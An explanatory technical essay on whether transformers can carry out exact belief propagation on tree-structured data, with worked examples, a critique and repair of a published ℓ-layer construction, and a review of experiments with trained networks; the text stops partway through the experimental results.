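# Can transformers carry out belief propagation and other exact inference with few layers and heads?

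## Exact inference on a tree, and what a transformer has to work with

Belief propagation computes the probabilities of unobserved variables from the values of observed ones. It applies when the variables form a graph in which only neighbours influence each other directly, and it passes short vectors, called messages, along the edges. If the graph has no loops, the results are the true conditional probabilities under the model. Computing these is called exact inference. Judea Pearl published the algorithm in 1982. Engineers use versions of it to decode error-correcting codes, and the forward-backward algorithm and the Kalman smoother are special cases, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *The sum-product algorithm* explains.

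A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes a sequence through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has one or more attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. Belief propagation runs in sequential steps, and a taller tree needs more of them. One question is how many layers and heads a transformer needs to carry out the algorithm, or at least to produce the same probabilities another way. Another is whether networks trained on tree-structured data end up doing anything similar. The second question is much harder to settle, mostly because the answer depends on what counts as "exact".

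### A tree with hidden parents

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences generated by a full binary tree. The root takes one of q symbols at random, with known probabilities. It then produces an ordered pair of children according to a transition tensor M, whose entry M(a → b, c) is the probability that a parent with symbol a produces a left child b and a right child c. Each child produces its own pair using the same tensor. After ℓ generations there are n = 2^ℓ leaves, and an observer sees only these. In masked prediction, the observer sees all but one of the leaves and must give the probability of each symbol at the missing position.

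Belief propagation computes two messages for every node i, each with one number per symbol. The upward message up(i, a) is proportional to the probability of the observed leaves at or below node i, supposing that i has symbol a. The downward message down(i, a) is proportional to the probability that i has symbol a given all the other observed leaves. For a parent p with left child l and right child r, the upward rule is

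up(p, a) ∝ Σ M(a → b, c) · up(l, b) · up(r, c), summed over all b and c,

and the downward rule for the left child is

down(l, b) ∝ Σ down(p, a) · M(a → b, c) · up(r, c), summed over all a and c.

The rule for the right child swaps the roles of the two children. The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the entries add up to one". Once both messages have reached node i, its marginal, the probability distribution of that one variable given everything observed, is

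P(i = a | observed leaves) ∝ up(i, a) · down(i, a).

To start the recursion, an observed leaf sends an upward message with 1 at its own symbol and 0 elsewhere, a masked leaf sends one with the same number at every symbol, and the root's downward message is its prior distribution. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) uses the same two rules to compute the best possible denoising of noisy leaves. In its model, a parent can have more than two children, and every permitted production is equally likely, so a table of ones and zeros replaces M.

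### Why the messages give the true probabilities

Computing a marginal from its definition means summing the joint probability over every possible assignment of symbols to the other unobserved nodes. The number of terms grows exponentially, reaching 2⁹⁹ with 100 binary variables, so this is impractical for all but small problems. *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) starts from this difficulty. On a tree, the sum is tractable because cutting the tree at any node i separates it into two parts, one below i and one outside it. Once the symbol at i is fixed, no factor in the joint probability involves unobserved variables from both parts. The distributive law then turns the sum of products over both parts into a product of two sums. The sum over the part below i is the upward message, and the sum over the part outside it is the downward message. Each sum covers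 a smaller tree, which can be split in the same way until only single nodes remain.

Montanari (2011) makes this argument rigorous in *Lecture Notes for Stat 375*, proving that on a tree the message equations have exactly one solution, that this solution gives the true marginals, and that repeated parallel updating reaches it in as many rounds as the tree's diameter, the length of its longest path. (When the graph has loops, the two sides of a cut can share variables, and the same updates in general give only an approximation.) Even on small trees, message passing takes far less computation than summing over every assignment. With ℓ = 4, q = 4 and one leaf masked, there are 16 unknown symbols and so about 4.3 billion assignments, whereas the two message rules involve 2,880 terms altogether.

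Pearl (1982), in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, assumes that siblings are independent once their parent is known, and Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2019), in *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?*, likewise describe belief propagation as relying on the independence of a node's neighbours given that node. This holds in the trees they study, where each child copies or changes its parent's symbol separately. It fails in the pair model because M draws the two children together. For instance, a parent might always produce two equal symbols. Belief propagation is still exact in Montanari's version, which treats the parent and its two children as members of a single factor, a function of all three symbols, because the graph of variables and factors is still a tree. However, a message can no longer pass from child to parent on its own. Every update has to multiply the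 messages of two siblings, and a transformer carrying out these updates has to compute that product.

### A tree with four leaves

Let q = 2 and ℓ = 2, with a root that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A parent with symbol 1 produces the pair (1, 1) with probability 0.8 and (2, 2) with probability 0.2. A parent with symbol 2 produces (1, 2) with probability 0.6 and (2, 1) with probability 0.4. The root's children are X and Y. Leaves 1 and 2 are the children of X, and leaves 3 and 4 are the children of Y. Leaf 1 is masked, and leaves 2, 3 and 4 have symbols 1, 1 and 2.

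The upward pass starts at X. Its right child is 1, so the pair is either (1, 1) from parent 1 or (2, 1) from parent 2, in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4. At Y the observed pair is (1, 2), which only parent 2 can produce. The root's children are therefore either (1, 2), which come from symbol 2, or (2, 2), which come from symbol 1. The downward pass combines the root's prior with the message from Y to get a message for X, then combines that message with leaf 2 to get a message for leaf 1.

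| Message | Before rescaling (symbol 1, symbol 2) | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| up, X | 0.8, 0.4 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| up, Y | 0, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| up, root | 0.2 × 1/3, 0.6 × 2/3 | 1/7, 6/7 |
| down, root | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| down, X | 1/2 × 0.6, 1/2 × 0.2 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| down, leaf 1 | 3/4 × 0.8, 1/4 × 0.4 | 6/7, 1/7 |

Leaf 1 is masked, so its upward message is uniform and its downward message is already its marginal. The leaf takes the value 1 with probability 6/7 and the value 2 with probability 1/7.

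This is easy to check by hand because no pair in the example has two possible parents. (Garnier-Brun and colleagues impose the same restriction on their tables, although the message rules do not need it.) Each value of leaf 1 therefore fixes the whole tree. If leaf 1 is 1, the tree has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144. If leaf 1 is 2, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, which gives a ratio of six to one.

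The far half of the tree affects the answer. If leaves 3 and 4 had been 1 and 1, the probability that leaf 1 is 1 would have been 4/5 instead of 6/7. A network that used only the neighbouring leaf could not get both cases right. But the difference is small, and distant leaves typically carry weak evidence in these models. This is one reason why testing whether a trained network uses the whole tree takes some care.

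### What one transformer layer computes

A transformer first turns each symbol in the sequence into a vector and adds information about the symbol's position. The network's width is the number of coordinates in each vector. Each layer then does two things to the vectors.

Attention comes first. From its own vector, every position computes a query, a key and a value, each by a linear map that training determines. The score s(i, j) is the dot product of position i's query with position j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into weights,

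w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, m), summed over all positions m,

which are positive and add up to one. The head's output at position i is the average of all the values under these weights. A layer with several heads does this several times in parallel, with separate linear maps, and combines the results.

The feed-forward network comes second. It takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero (the "ReLU" function), and multiplies the result by another matrix. It applies the same two matrices at every position and moves no information between positions. Residual connections add each part's output to its input, so a layer can write new numbers into some coordinates and leave the rest as they were. Normalisation steps limit the size of the vectors. In the networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues train, the vectors have 128 coordinates and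 the feed-forward network has 2,048 hidden units.

This division of labour fits belief propagation reasonably well. In an upward step, attention can bring the messages of two siblings to one position. The feed-forward network, whose weights can hold M, can then multiply the messages, weight the products by the entries of M and sum them. The attention average cannot do the multiplication, because with the weights w(i, j) fixed it is a linear function of the values, and the upward rule is not linear in the two messages jointly. The transformer also has one position per leaf and none for X, Y or the root, so the vectors at the leaves must store the messages of their ancestors as well as their own.

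All of this describes an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, which most chat models use, a mask blocks attention to later positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) studies a strict version of the mask, under which a position cannot attend even to itself. In the four-leaf tree, leaf 1 comes first in the sequence and all the evidence about it comes later. A decoder therefore has no evidence at that position and would have to produce the answer at the end of the sequence, while an encoder can produce it at the masked position. This makes masked prediction on a tree a natural task for encoders, and a result about them does not carry over to decoders without further argument.

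### The obvious translation takes 2ℓ layers

The simplest way to implement the algorithm in a transformer is to give each message step its own layer. A layer processes all positions in parallel, so it can compute all the messages at one level of the tree. Different levels need separate layers, at least in this construction, because the messages at each level depend on those from the level before. The upward pass therefore takes ℓ layers and the downward pass another ℓ.

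The four-leaf tree therefore needs four layers. Layer 1 computes the upward messages of X and Y, and layer 2 computes the root's. Layer 3 sends a message down to X, and layer 4 sends one down to leaf 1. A tree with 16 leaves needs eight layers, and one with 1,024 leaves needs twenty. The required number of layers grows slowly with sequence length n, as 2 log₂ n, but a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers.

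The count agrees with classical results on parallel message passing. MIT OpenCourseWare treats each vertex as a small processor and shows that all the messages are ready after as many clock cycles as the diameter of the tree. Pearl gives the same figure for his scheme. In a binary tree of height ℓ, the diameter is 2ℓ edges, the length of a path from a leaf up to the root and down to a leaf on the other side. Garnier-Brun and colleagues put belief propagation on the full tree at 2(ℓ + 1) steps in one place and 2ℓ layers in another, presumably because the first figure includes updates at the root and the leaves. A careful schedule can also save a step. In the table above, the downward message to X uses the root's prior and the message from Y, but not the root's upward message, so such a schedule would finish leaf 1 in three layers.

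This particular translation uses 2ℓ layers, but that doesn't prove a transformer needs that many. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give a different recursion that produces the same marginals in ℓ layers by storing more numbers at each position.

### Three meanings of "exact"

Papers on this subject call very different results exact, and the four-leaf tree is enough to tell them apart.

In the strictest sense, inference is exact if the network would output the true probability when every number inside it had unlimited precision. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proves a theorem of this type. It gives explicit weights with which one pass through the transformer performs one round of belief propagation on any graph whose factors each join two variables, and it shows that repeating the pass at least as many times as the diameter of a tree gives the exact posterior at every node. No physical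 computer has unlimited precision, so inference cannot be exact in this sense even on the four-leaf tree, where the answer, 6/7, has no finite binary expansion and therefore equals no ordinary floating-point number.

The rounding error has no practical importance for a small tree, but it matters when a theorem covers sequences of every length, because a single number with unlimited precision can hold an unlimited amount of information. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists published results with their assumptions and shows how much the results can depend on precision. According to one result, transformers with unlimited precision can recognise any recursively enumerable language, meaning any language whose members a computer program could confirm. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* instead allows only a finite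 set of values, as real hardware does. A claim about how many layers are enough is hard to interpret without knowing what precision it assumes.

A weaker claim is equality to any chosen accuracy. Somebody names a tolerance, and there are weights that keep the error below it. The construction of Garnier-Brun and colleagues belongs here, and the reason is the product of sibling messages. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and no such function equals a product over a whole range of inputs. Their way around this is the identity

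xy = ½ [(x + y)² − x² − y²],

which reduces multiplication to squaring, together with a piecewise-linear approximation of the square. Ten equal pieces approximate x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and a hundred pieces with an error of at most 0.000025. Attention has a similar limitation. Softmax weights are never zero, so a head that should ignore a position can only give it a very small weight, and the construction gets there by making certain entries of the weight matrices large. Better accuracy thus costs hidden units and larger weights, while the number of layers stays the same. What such a result leaves open is how quickly the errors build up. An error in a low message feeds into every message above it, and rescaling can magnify it when the observed leaves are improbable under every parent.

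For trained networks, the claim is usually of a third kind, agreement on the inputs tested. The weights are learned, not chosen to match the algorithm, so researchers compare the network's outputs with the true probabilities on a sample and report how close they are. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers learn to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the visible symbols. At the training length of 20, the uncertainty of the network's predictions follows the true curve almost perfectly. At lengths 30 and 50, the error grows steadily with position. The paper takes this smooth growth as a sign that the network runs a step-by-step procedure and has not memorised sequences of length 20. That may well be right, but a network can be nearly exact at length 20 and clearly inexact at 50. The comparison also uses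 entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which is the same for the correct answer (6/7, 1/7) and the reversed answer (1/7, 6/7). Comparing whole distributions, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues do, is a stricter test.

A test of this kind is more informative when it covers more of the possible inputs. The four-leaf tree has only 32 possible inputs with one masked leaf, so all of them can be tested. A tree with 16 leaves and four symbols has about 17 billion such inputs. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare their network with belief propagation on 10,000 sequences from the training distribution and find a close match. They find a looser match on sequences of uniformly random symbols. The close match is good evidence about typical inputs, but the looser one is a reason not to assume the same accuracy on inputs the tree would rarely produce.

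## Belief propagation in ℓ layers with one attention head

Garnier-Brun and colleagues give the shorter recursion in Appendix F of their 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper. They set out weights that let an encoder with ℓ layers and one attention head per layer compute the marginal of a masked leaf on the full tree. A tree with 16 leaves then needs four layers instead of eight.

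The idea is sound. Each leaf keeps a small table in which the answer builds up on the way to the root, so no downward pass is needed. However, the printed equations don't quite work, and following them literally can give badly wrong probabilities even with four leaves. The faults can be fixed without adding a layer, though some of the fixes need extra width or hidden units that the paper does not count.

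### What each position stores

Every position in the sequence belongs to one leaf, and its vector has four parts.

| Part of the vector | Coordinates | With q = 4 and ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Table R, linking the leaf's own symbol to its current ancestor's | q² | 16 |
| Upward message of the current ancestor | q | 4 |
| Upward message from the complementary subtree | q | 4 |
| Path from the root to the leaf | ℓ | 4 |
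| Total | q² + 2q + ℓ | 28 |

The current ancestor is the leaf itself before layer 1 and the node t levels above it after layer t. The complementary subtree is the sibling branch that joins the leaf's own branch at the next level up. For leaf 1 in the four-leaf tree, this is leaf 2 in layer 1 and the half containing leaves 3 and 4 in layer 2. A leaf's complementary subtrees never overlap, and together they contain every other leaf, so the messages from them, one per subtree, together carry all the evidence from the rest of the sequence.

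The path has one entry per turn, −1 for left and +1 for right, and stays the same throughout. The upward message starts as in ordinary belief propagation, and the slot for the complementary message starts empty.

A width of 28 fits easily into the 128 coordinates of the trained networks. Garnier-Brun and colleagues separate the positional coordinates from the rest to make the argument easier to follow. They did not impose this separation in training, and they say the construction is not an exact account of what the trained networks compute.

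### Attending to the complementary subtree

In layer t, the head at leaf i should attend to the 2^(t−1) leaves of the complementary subtree and ignore the others. These leaves share the first ℓ − t turns of i's path and differ from it at the next turn. Their later turns don't matter. If p(i, r) is the r-th turn on the path to leaf i, a suitable score is

s(i, j) = β · [p(i, 1) · p(j, 1) + … + p(i, ℓ−t) · p(j, ℓ−t) − p(i, ℓ−t+1) · p(j, ℓ−t+1)],

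where β is a large positive number. Each product is +1 if the two leaves turn the same way and −1 if they don't, and the minus sign rewards a difference at the last turn compared. A leaf in the complementary subtree therefore gets the highest possible score, β times the number of turns compared. Every turn that goes the wrong way costs 2β. Leaf i itself has exactly one such turn, the last, so the head largely ignores its own position. The symbols play no part in any of this, and the head attends to the same places whatever the sequence.

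Some weight always leaks to other leaves. The paper requires only that β be much larger than 1, but the leak has an exact formula. Layer t compares L = ℓ − t + 1 turns. The number of leaves with e wrong turns is 2^(t−1) times the number of ways to choose e turns out of L, so by the binomial theorem the weight on the complementary subtree is

1 / (1 + exp(−2β))^L.

The leak is therefore roughly L · exp(−2β). With 16 leaves it looks like this:

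| Layer | Leaves in the complementary subtree | Turns compared | Leak, β = 3 | Leak, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.99% | 0.018% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.74% | 0.014% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.49% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.005% |

Longer sequences hardly change the β required. With 1,024 leaves, β = 8.1 keeps the leak below one part in a million in every layer. The trained architecture divides scores by the square root of the width, so its weights have to be larger by that factor, about 5 for a width of 28.

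The first repair is to this score, which the paper writes as a matrix between the two path vectors. The part of the matrix that compares the shared turns appears as β times a bold 1 with the dimensions of a square block. This block has to be the identity matrix, which compares the first turn with the first, the second with the second and so on. The head then does what the accompanying text describes. But a bold 1 usually means a block filled with ones, which would multiply the sum of one leaf's turns by the sum of the other's. Two leaves can have equal sums without sharing any ancestor except the root. In a tree with eight leaves, for example, if a leaf's path begins left, right, its first two turns add up to zero, so in layer 1 the head could not tell the four sibling pairs apart and would average over one leaf from each. The problem does not arise in the four-leaf tree because its block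 never has more than one entry.

The head averages the upward messages it attends to, whereas belief propagation multiplies messages and never averages them. The averaging does no harm because all the leaves below a given node hold identical copies of that node's message, each computed from the same two children. No information is missing when some leaves are masked, although the paper presents the averaging as a way to recover information in that case. A masked leaf starts with a uniform message, combines it with its sibling's in layer 1, and from then on holds the same message as its sibling. The computation is redundant, since on a 16-leaf tree eight positions compute the same message for each child of the root.

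### Products from squares

The feed-forward network now has the ancestor's message and the complementary subtree's message, sib, at the same position, which is enough to apply the upward rule. An early version of the paper only noted that a two-layer network can approximate this rule. The later version gives a construction that writes each product in terms of the three squares (x + y)², x² and y². The first weight matrix forms the sums, the hidden units square them, and the second matrix weights the squares by the entries of M and adds them up.

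For the upward message this takes q² squares of sums and 2q squares of single entries, or 24 in all when q = 4. Updating R takes more, because each of its q² entries has to be multiplied by each of the q entries of sib. This adds q³ squares of sums and q² squares of single entries, for a total of q³ + 2q² + 2q, or 104 when q = 4. The paper puts the number of hidden units at order q³ in general, and at order q² for its own grammar, in which each pair of children has only one possible parent. The q² figure is right for the upward messages, but updating R still needs q³ products if the network forms them this way, because every pair of children can occur and R has a separate entry for each leaf symbol.

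The network needs more hidden units than this count for two reasons. First, the feed-forward network applies the same weights at every position, but the order of the arguments in M depends on whether the leaf is under a left or a right child. Garnier-Brun and colleagues observe that the path vector contains this information, but they don't say how fixed weights can use it. One way is to build every hidden unit twice, once for each side, and feed the relevant turn from the path vector into both copies with a large coefficient, so that the copy for the wrong side receives a large negative input and outputs zero. This doubles the 104 squares to 208. Second, because of the residual connection, the network must subtract the old messages and the old table. This takes only one unit per coordinate, since none of these numbers is negative.

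ReLU units approximate each square with a piecewise linear function. If the breakpoints are a distance h apart, the error in a product is at most h²/4. The probabilities M(a → b, c) for a given parent symbol sum to one, so the new error in each entry of the message or the table is also at most h²/4 before rescaling. When one of the two factors is 0 or 1 and the breakpoints include 1, the errors in the three squares cancel, and the product is exact. Layer 1 therefore adds no error when only one leaf is masked.

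With segments of length h = 0.1, the error per entry is at most 0.0025. A sum ranges from 0 to 2 and needs twenty segments, while a single entry needs ten. For q = 4, counting both copies, the construction needs about 3,700 hidden units per layer, while the trained networks have 2,048. The construction is wasteful, and a better one may well fit within 2,048, but the number of hidden units matches the experiments less well than the width does.

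### A table in place of the downward pass

The steps so far cover the upward pass, which any construction could do in ℓ layers. The downward pass is the difficult part because it starts at the root, where information about the far half of the tree arrives only in the last layer.

It helps to write the downward rule as a product of matrices. For a given leaf, let sib(t, k) be the message from its complementary subtree in layer t, and define a q-by-q matrix

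A_t(b, h) = Σ M(b → h, k) · sib(t, k), summed over k,

again with the children swapped if the leaf's branch is on the right. This matrix links the symbol h of the leaf's ancestor at one level to the symbol b of the ancestor above it, taking the evidence in the sibling branch into account. If "prior" is the row of root probabilities, the downward message to the leaf is

down(leaf) ∝ prior · A_ℓ · A_(ℓ−1) · … · A_1.

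Ordinary belief propagation works through this product from the left. It multiplies the prior by A_ℓ, the result by A_(ℓ−1) and so on, which means that it first needs the matrix that becomes available last. But matrix multiplication is associative, and the same product can start from the right. Set R_0 to the identity matrix and let

R_t = A_t · R_(t−1).

Layer 1 has what it needs for A_1, layer 2 has what it needs for A_2, and the table is complete when the upward pass reaches the root. All that remains is to weight the rows by the prior and add them up. (The paper assumes a uniform prior, so it only adds them up.)

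Up to a common constant, R_t(b, a) is the probability, given that the leaf's current ancestor has symbol b, that the leaf has symbol a and the other leaves below that ancestor have their observed symbols. The computation covers all q values of b, so it does not need the ancestor's actual symbol, and these possibilities are resolved only at the root, at the end. The leaf's own observed symbol never enters R, so after the last layer every position holds the distribution of its symbol given all the others, whichever leaf is masked.

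The hidden layer grows because multiplying two q-by-q matrices takes q³ products, while multiplying a vector by a matrix takes q². The extra memory is less of a burden than the paper suggests when it notes that with 2ℓ layers each position could store q numbers instead of q². A downward pass uses the sibling messages again, in reverse order, so the network has to store them until then. For this reason, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, build a theoretical two-pass network for next-token prediction whose vectors accumulate the upward messages of successive levels. This takes about ℓq numbers per position. For q = ℓ = 4 that is 16, the same as the table. The table takes more room only when there are more symbols than levels, but it can take much more, since with 1,000 symbols it has a million entries.

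Doshi and colleagues describe another way to avoid a layer-by-layer descent, which they credit to Zhiling Zhou, Tianhao Wang and Zhuoran Yang. The network stores all the sibling messages until the upward pass is over, and a single final block then computes the whole downward chain, for a total of ℓ + 1 steps. That block must evaluate a function of all the stored messages together, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues' table spreads the work over the layers, with each layer multiplying only two things at a time. Both shortcuts rely on a tree whose shape is known in advance, because a leaf's position alone determines which messages to combine.

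### The four-leaf tree in two layers

In the four-leaf example, leaf 1 is masked and leaves 2, 3 and 4 have symbols 1, 1 and 2. Two-pass belief propagation gave a probability of 6/7 that leaf 1 has symbol 1.

In layer 1, leaf 1 attends to leaf 2 and receives the message (1, 0). Only two pairs have 1 as their right child. Parent 1 produces (1, 1) with probability 0.8, and parent 2 produces (2, 1) with probability 0.4. Multiplying the identity table by this matrix gives

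| R after layer 1 | Leaf 1 has symbol 1 | Leaf 1 has symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X has symbol 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| X has symbol 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the same layer, leaves 3 and 4 attend to each other and both work out that Y must have symbol 2.

In layer 2, leaf 1 attends to leaves 3 and 4 and receives their common message (0, 1). With Y equal to 2, the root's children are either (2, 2), which root symbol 1 produces with probability 0.2, or (1, 2), which root symbol 2 produces with probability 0.6. The first case picks out the second row of the old table and the second case picks out the first:

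| R after layer 2 | Leaf 1 has symbol 1 | Leaf 1 has symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Root has symbol 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Root has symbol 2 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 |

The two root symbols are equally likely, so we can add the columns. This gives 0.48 and 0.08, which rescale to 6/7 and 1/7. The answer is the same as before, but it took two layers instead of four.

With β = 3 and exact multiplication, imperfect attention changes the result only slightly. The two layers compute a probability of 0.856 that leaf 1 has the value 1, compared with the true probability of 0.857. The effect can be larger when the observed leaves are improbable, because the correct contributions are then small compared with the leaked ones.

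### The first layer and the starting table

The paper's equations for R use its indices inconsistently. In the general recursion, the index for the leaf's symbol stays fixed from layer to layer, and the index for the ancestor's symbol changes. The separate formula for layer 1 swaps the two indices. A network that used both equations as printed would, in layer 2, use the leaf's symbol in place of the symbol of X.

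This does not show up in the worked example, because the table after layer 1 is diagonal and swapping its indices leaves it unchanged. Suppose instead that leaf 2 has symbol 2 and the other leaves stay as they were. The tree then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if leaf 1 is 1, and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036 if leaf 1 is 2. The two values are therefore equally likely, but the equations as printed give them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

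Using the general recursion from the start, without the special formula, also fails because the paper sets every entry of the initial table to 1/q. The columns for the different leaf symbols then start out equal, the recursion keeps them equal, and the final answer is uniform whatever the evidence. Starting from the identity table fixes both problems, because the general recursion then produces the correct table in layer 1 without a special case.

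### One common constant

The recursion for R also contains the sign ∝, but the whole table must share one constant. An upward message is a single vector, so rescaling it to add up to one is harmless. The paper describes the table as q separate vectors, one for each leaf symbol, so a reader might well rescale each of these in the same way. That would make the result wrong, because the entries of the final marginal are the sums of those vectors, and every sum would equal one. In the four-leaf example, rescaling the vectors separately after both layers gives 1/2 and 1/2, and doing so only after layer 1 gives 3/4 and 1/4.

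A network could in principle skip rescaling, because the raw messages on a fixed tree are probabilities with the correct ratios. But they become very small. With q = 4 and typical production probabilities around 1/4, the raw message from a subtree with eight leaves has entries of about 4⁻⁷, or 0.00006, far below the error of 0.0025 in the example above. Multiplying each layer's output by a fixed number would keep typical messages at a reasonable size, but not the messages of improbable sequences. Dividing each message by its sum is better, and a ReLU network can approximate division over a bounded range. The paper does not give the number of hidden units this would need.

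### Layer normalisation and the readout

The networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues train apply layer normalisation after both the attention step and the feed-forward step, but Appendix F never mentions it. At each position, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

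The division in layer normalisation rescales the whole table by one constant, but it also rescales the path by an amount that can vary from one position to the next, which disturbs the attention scores. The subtraction is worse because it turns zeros into negative numbers. A somewhat wider vector avoids both problems. If the network stores the negative of every coordinate alongside it, the mean is always zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. If it also stores the constants 1,000 and −1,000, they dominate the standard deviation, which then varies by only about five parts in a million, and the learned scale can undo the division almost perfectly. These additions raise the width from 28 to 58, still well under 128. The written argument therefore has a gap because it doesn't account for layer normalisation, but layer normalisation doesn't prevent the result.

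The output needs a similar adjustment. The construction ends with numbers proportional to the marginal, which a final linear layer selects in the paper. In the trained networks, a softmax follows that layer and exponentiates its inputs, so the last feed-forward network would have to produce logarithms of the probabilities, with large negative numbers in place of the logarithm of zero. Again it can approximate them, but the recipe based on squares does not, and the resources this would require are unknown. Alternatively, one can leave out the softmax and divide the numbers by their sum outside the network.

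### Trees with a truncated top

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also study trees in which independent draws given the root replace the upper k levels. They suggest that ℓ − k layers are enough, with the last layer combining 2^k messages at the root. This count seems to be one too low. After ℓ − k layers, each leaf has the message of its own ancestor k levels below the root, but nothing from the other branches at that level. Collecting those messages takes another layer, for a total of ℓ − k + 1. For k = 1, this gives ℓ layers, as it should, because the tree then has the same shape as the full one.

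The extra layer also has to combine messages that differ, and for k above 1 a plain average would lose the differences between them. Since the branches are independent given the root, their likelihoods multiply, so the previous layer can convert each message into the log-likelihoods it implies for the root. Averaging these and multiplying by the number of branches gives the logarithm of the product, so one head is still enough.

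### U-Nets keep the two passes apart

A U-Net handles the downward pass differently. It is an image-processing network whose first half condenses the image step by step and whose second half expands it again, with skip connections that carry intermediate results from the first half to the second. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* pointed out that this layout resembles the upward and downward passes of belief propagation. In *U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (2025, first posted in April 2024), Mei turned this observation into a theorem about removing noise from the leaves of a tree. The first half of the network passes messages from the leaves to the root, the second half passes them back, and the skip connections supply the stored upward messages where the downward rule needs them. No position keeps a q-by-q table, and the network takes about 2ℓ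 steps.

Mei assumes that siblings are independent given their parent, which rules out the pair model, and that no factor in the model is zero. Independence makes the arithmetic much easier. The network stores logarithms of messages, so it can multiply the children's contributions by adding their logarithms, which the pooling steps of a U-Net can do without any squares. After each step, the network subtracts the largest stored entry of a message from all its entries, which is equivalent to dividing the message itself by a constant. This differs from the usual kinds of normalisation, and Mei chose it to limit the approximation error.

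In return, Mei's result gives an explicit error bound, which Appendix F does not have. In the tree notation above, a hidden width of order q³K²n · 18^ℓ / ε is enough for a root-mean-square error below ε, given enough training samples, where K limits how far any factor can be from 1. The factor 18^ℓ is about 105,000 for a tree of height four. Mei expects that a finer analysis could improve the bound, which does not establish how wide a U-Net must be in practice. The bound also applies to the weights that best fit the training sample, which gradient descent may not find.

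## What trained four-layer, one-head networks do on the same trees

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks with four layers and one attention head per layer, the size their construction requires, on trees with 16 leaves and four symbols. The outputs come close to the exact probabilities. When the test data come from a different tree, the networks also make the same errors as belief propagation based on the training tree. This is strong evidence about which function the networks compute, but the evidence about the steps they use is weaker, partly because masked prediction on the full tree requires much less than the whole algorithm.

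### The data and the two tasks

The main experiments all use the same randomly drawn transition tensor M. It assigns each of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols to exactly one of the four possible parents. Random log-normal weights make some of a parent's pairs much more likely than others. Experiments repeated with other tensors gave different numbers but the same overall picture.

The networks have the widths given in the first section and about 2.3 million weights in all. In root classification, the network receives all 16 leaves and predicts the root's symbol. A linear readout maps the concatenated final vectors of all 16 positions (16 × 128 numbers) to four scores. The main training set for the full tree had 2¹⁷ (131,072) labelled sequences. In masked prediction, the network receives 15 leaves, the readout uses only the vector at the masked position, and the training set had 2¹⁸ (262,144)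 sequences. Masked prediction took around a thousand passes through the data to approach the optimum, compared with around ten for root classification.

With enough data, the networks reached the best possible accuracy on both tasks. That is 100% for the root of the full tree, because the leaves determine every symbol above them. Any method that computes the right root would score the same, so perfect accuracy alone is little evidence of which method the networks use.

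### Truncated trees as a test

For a more informative comparison, Garnier-Brun and colleagues used the truncated trees from the previous section. At truncation level k, the generator draws the 2ᵏ nodes k steps below the root independently given the root's symbol, each with the same probabilities as in the full tree. Below that level, the pair model applies as before. With 16 leaves, k = 2 gives four blocks of four leaves, and k = 4 makes all the leaves independent given the root.

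Each truncated tree has its own exact algorithm, BP_k. Running BP_k on sequences from a different tree gives answers that are wrong in a predictable way. An example is the four-leaf tree from the first section, with leaf 1 hidden and symbols 1, 1 and 2 at leaves 2, 3 and 4.

| Tree assumed by the algorithm | Probability that leaf 1 has symbol 1 |
|---|---|
| Full tree (BP_0) | 0.857 |
| X and Y independent given the root (BP_1) | 0.788 |
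| All four leaves independent given the root (BP_2) | 0.738 |

A network that had learned BP_1 from truncated data should therefore output 0.788 even for a sequence from the full tree, where the correct value is 0.857. Predicting this specific error is a much stricter test than predicting a correct answer.

The root classifiers passed this test. Networks trained at k = 1 to 4 and tested on the full tree matched the accuracy of BP_k for the k they were trained on. A network trained on the full tree and tested on truncated data matched the accuracy of BP_0, which relies on correlations that the truncated data lack. In both cases, the optimal method for the test data would have done better.

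A loose rule of thumb seems unlikely to reproduce all these scores, but the grammar limits what the test can establish. Every pair of symbols has a parent, so every sequence of 16 symbols is possible at every truncation level. The training distribution therefore assigns definite root probabilities to every test sequence, including those from a different tree. A network that has learned the mapping from sequences to root probabilities well enough to extend it to unusual sequences will match BP_k, whatever steps it uses.

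### Matching the probabilities

The authors also compared the networks' full output distributions with the exact ones, because two methods can have the same average accuracy and still disagree on individual sequences. By the end of training, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal, was small.

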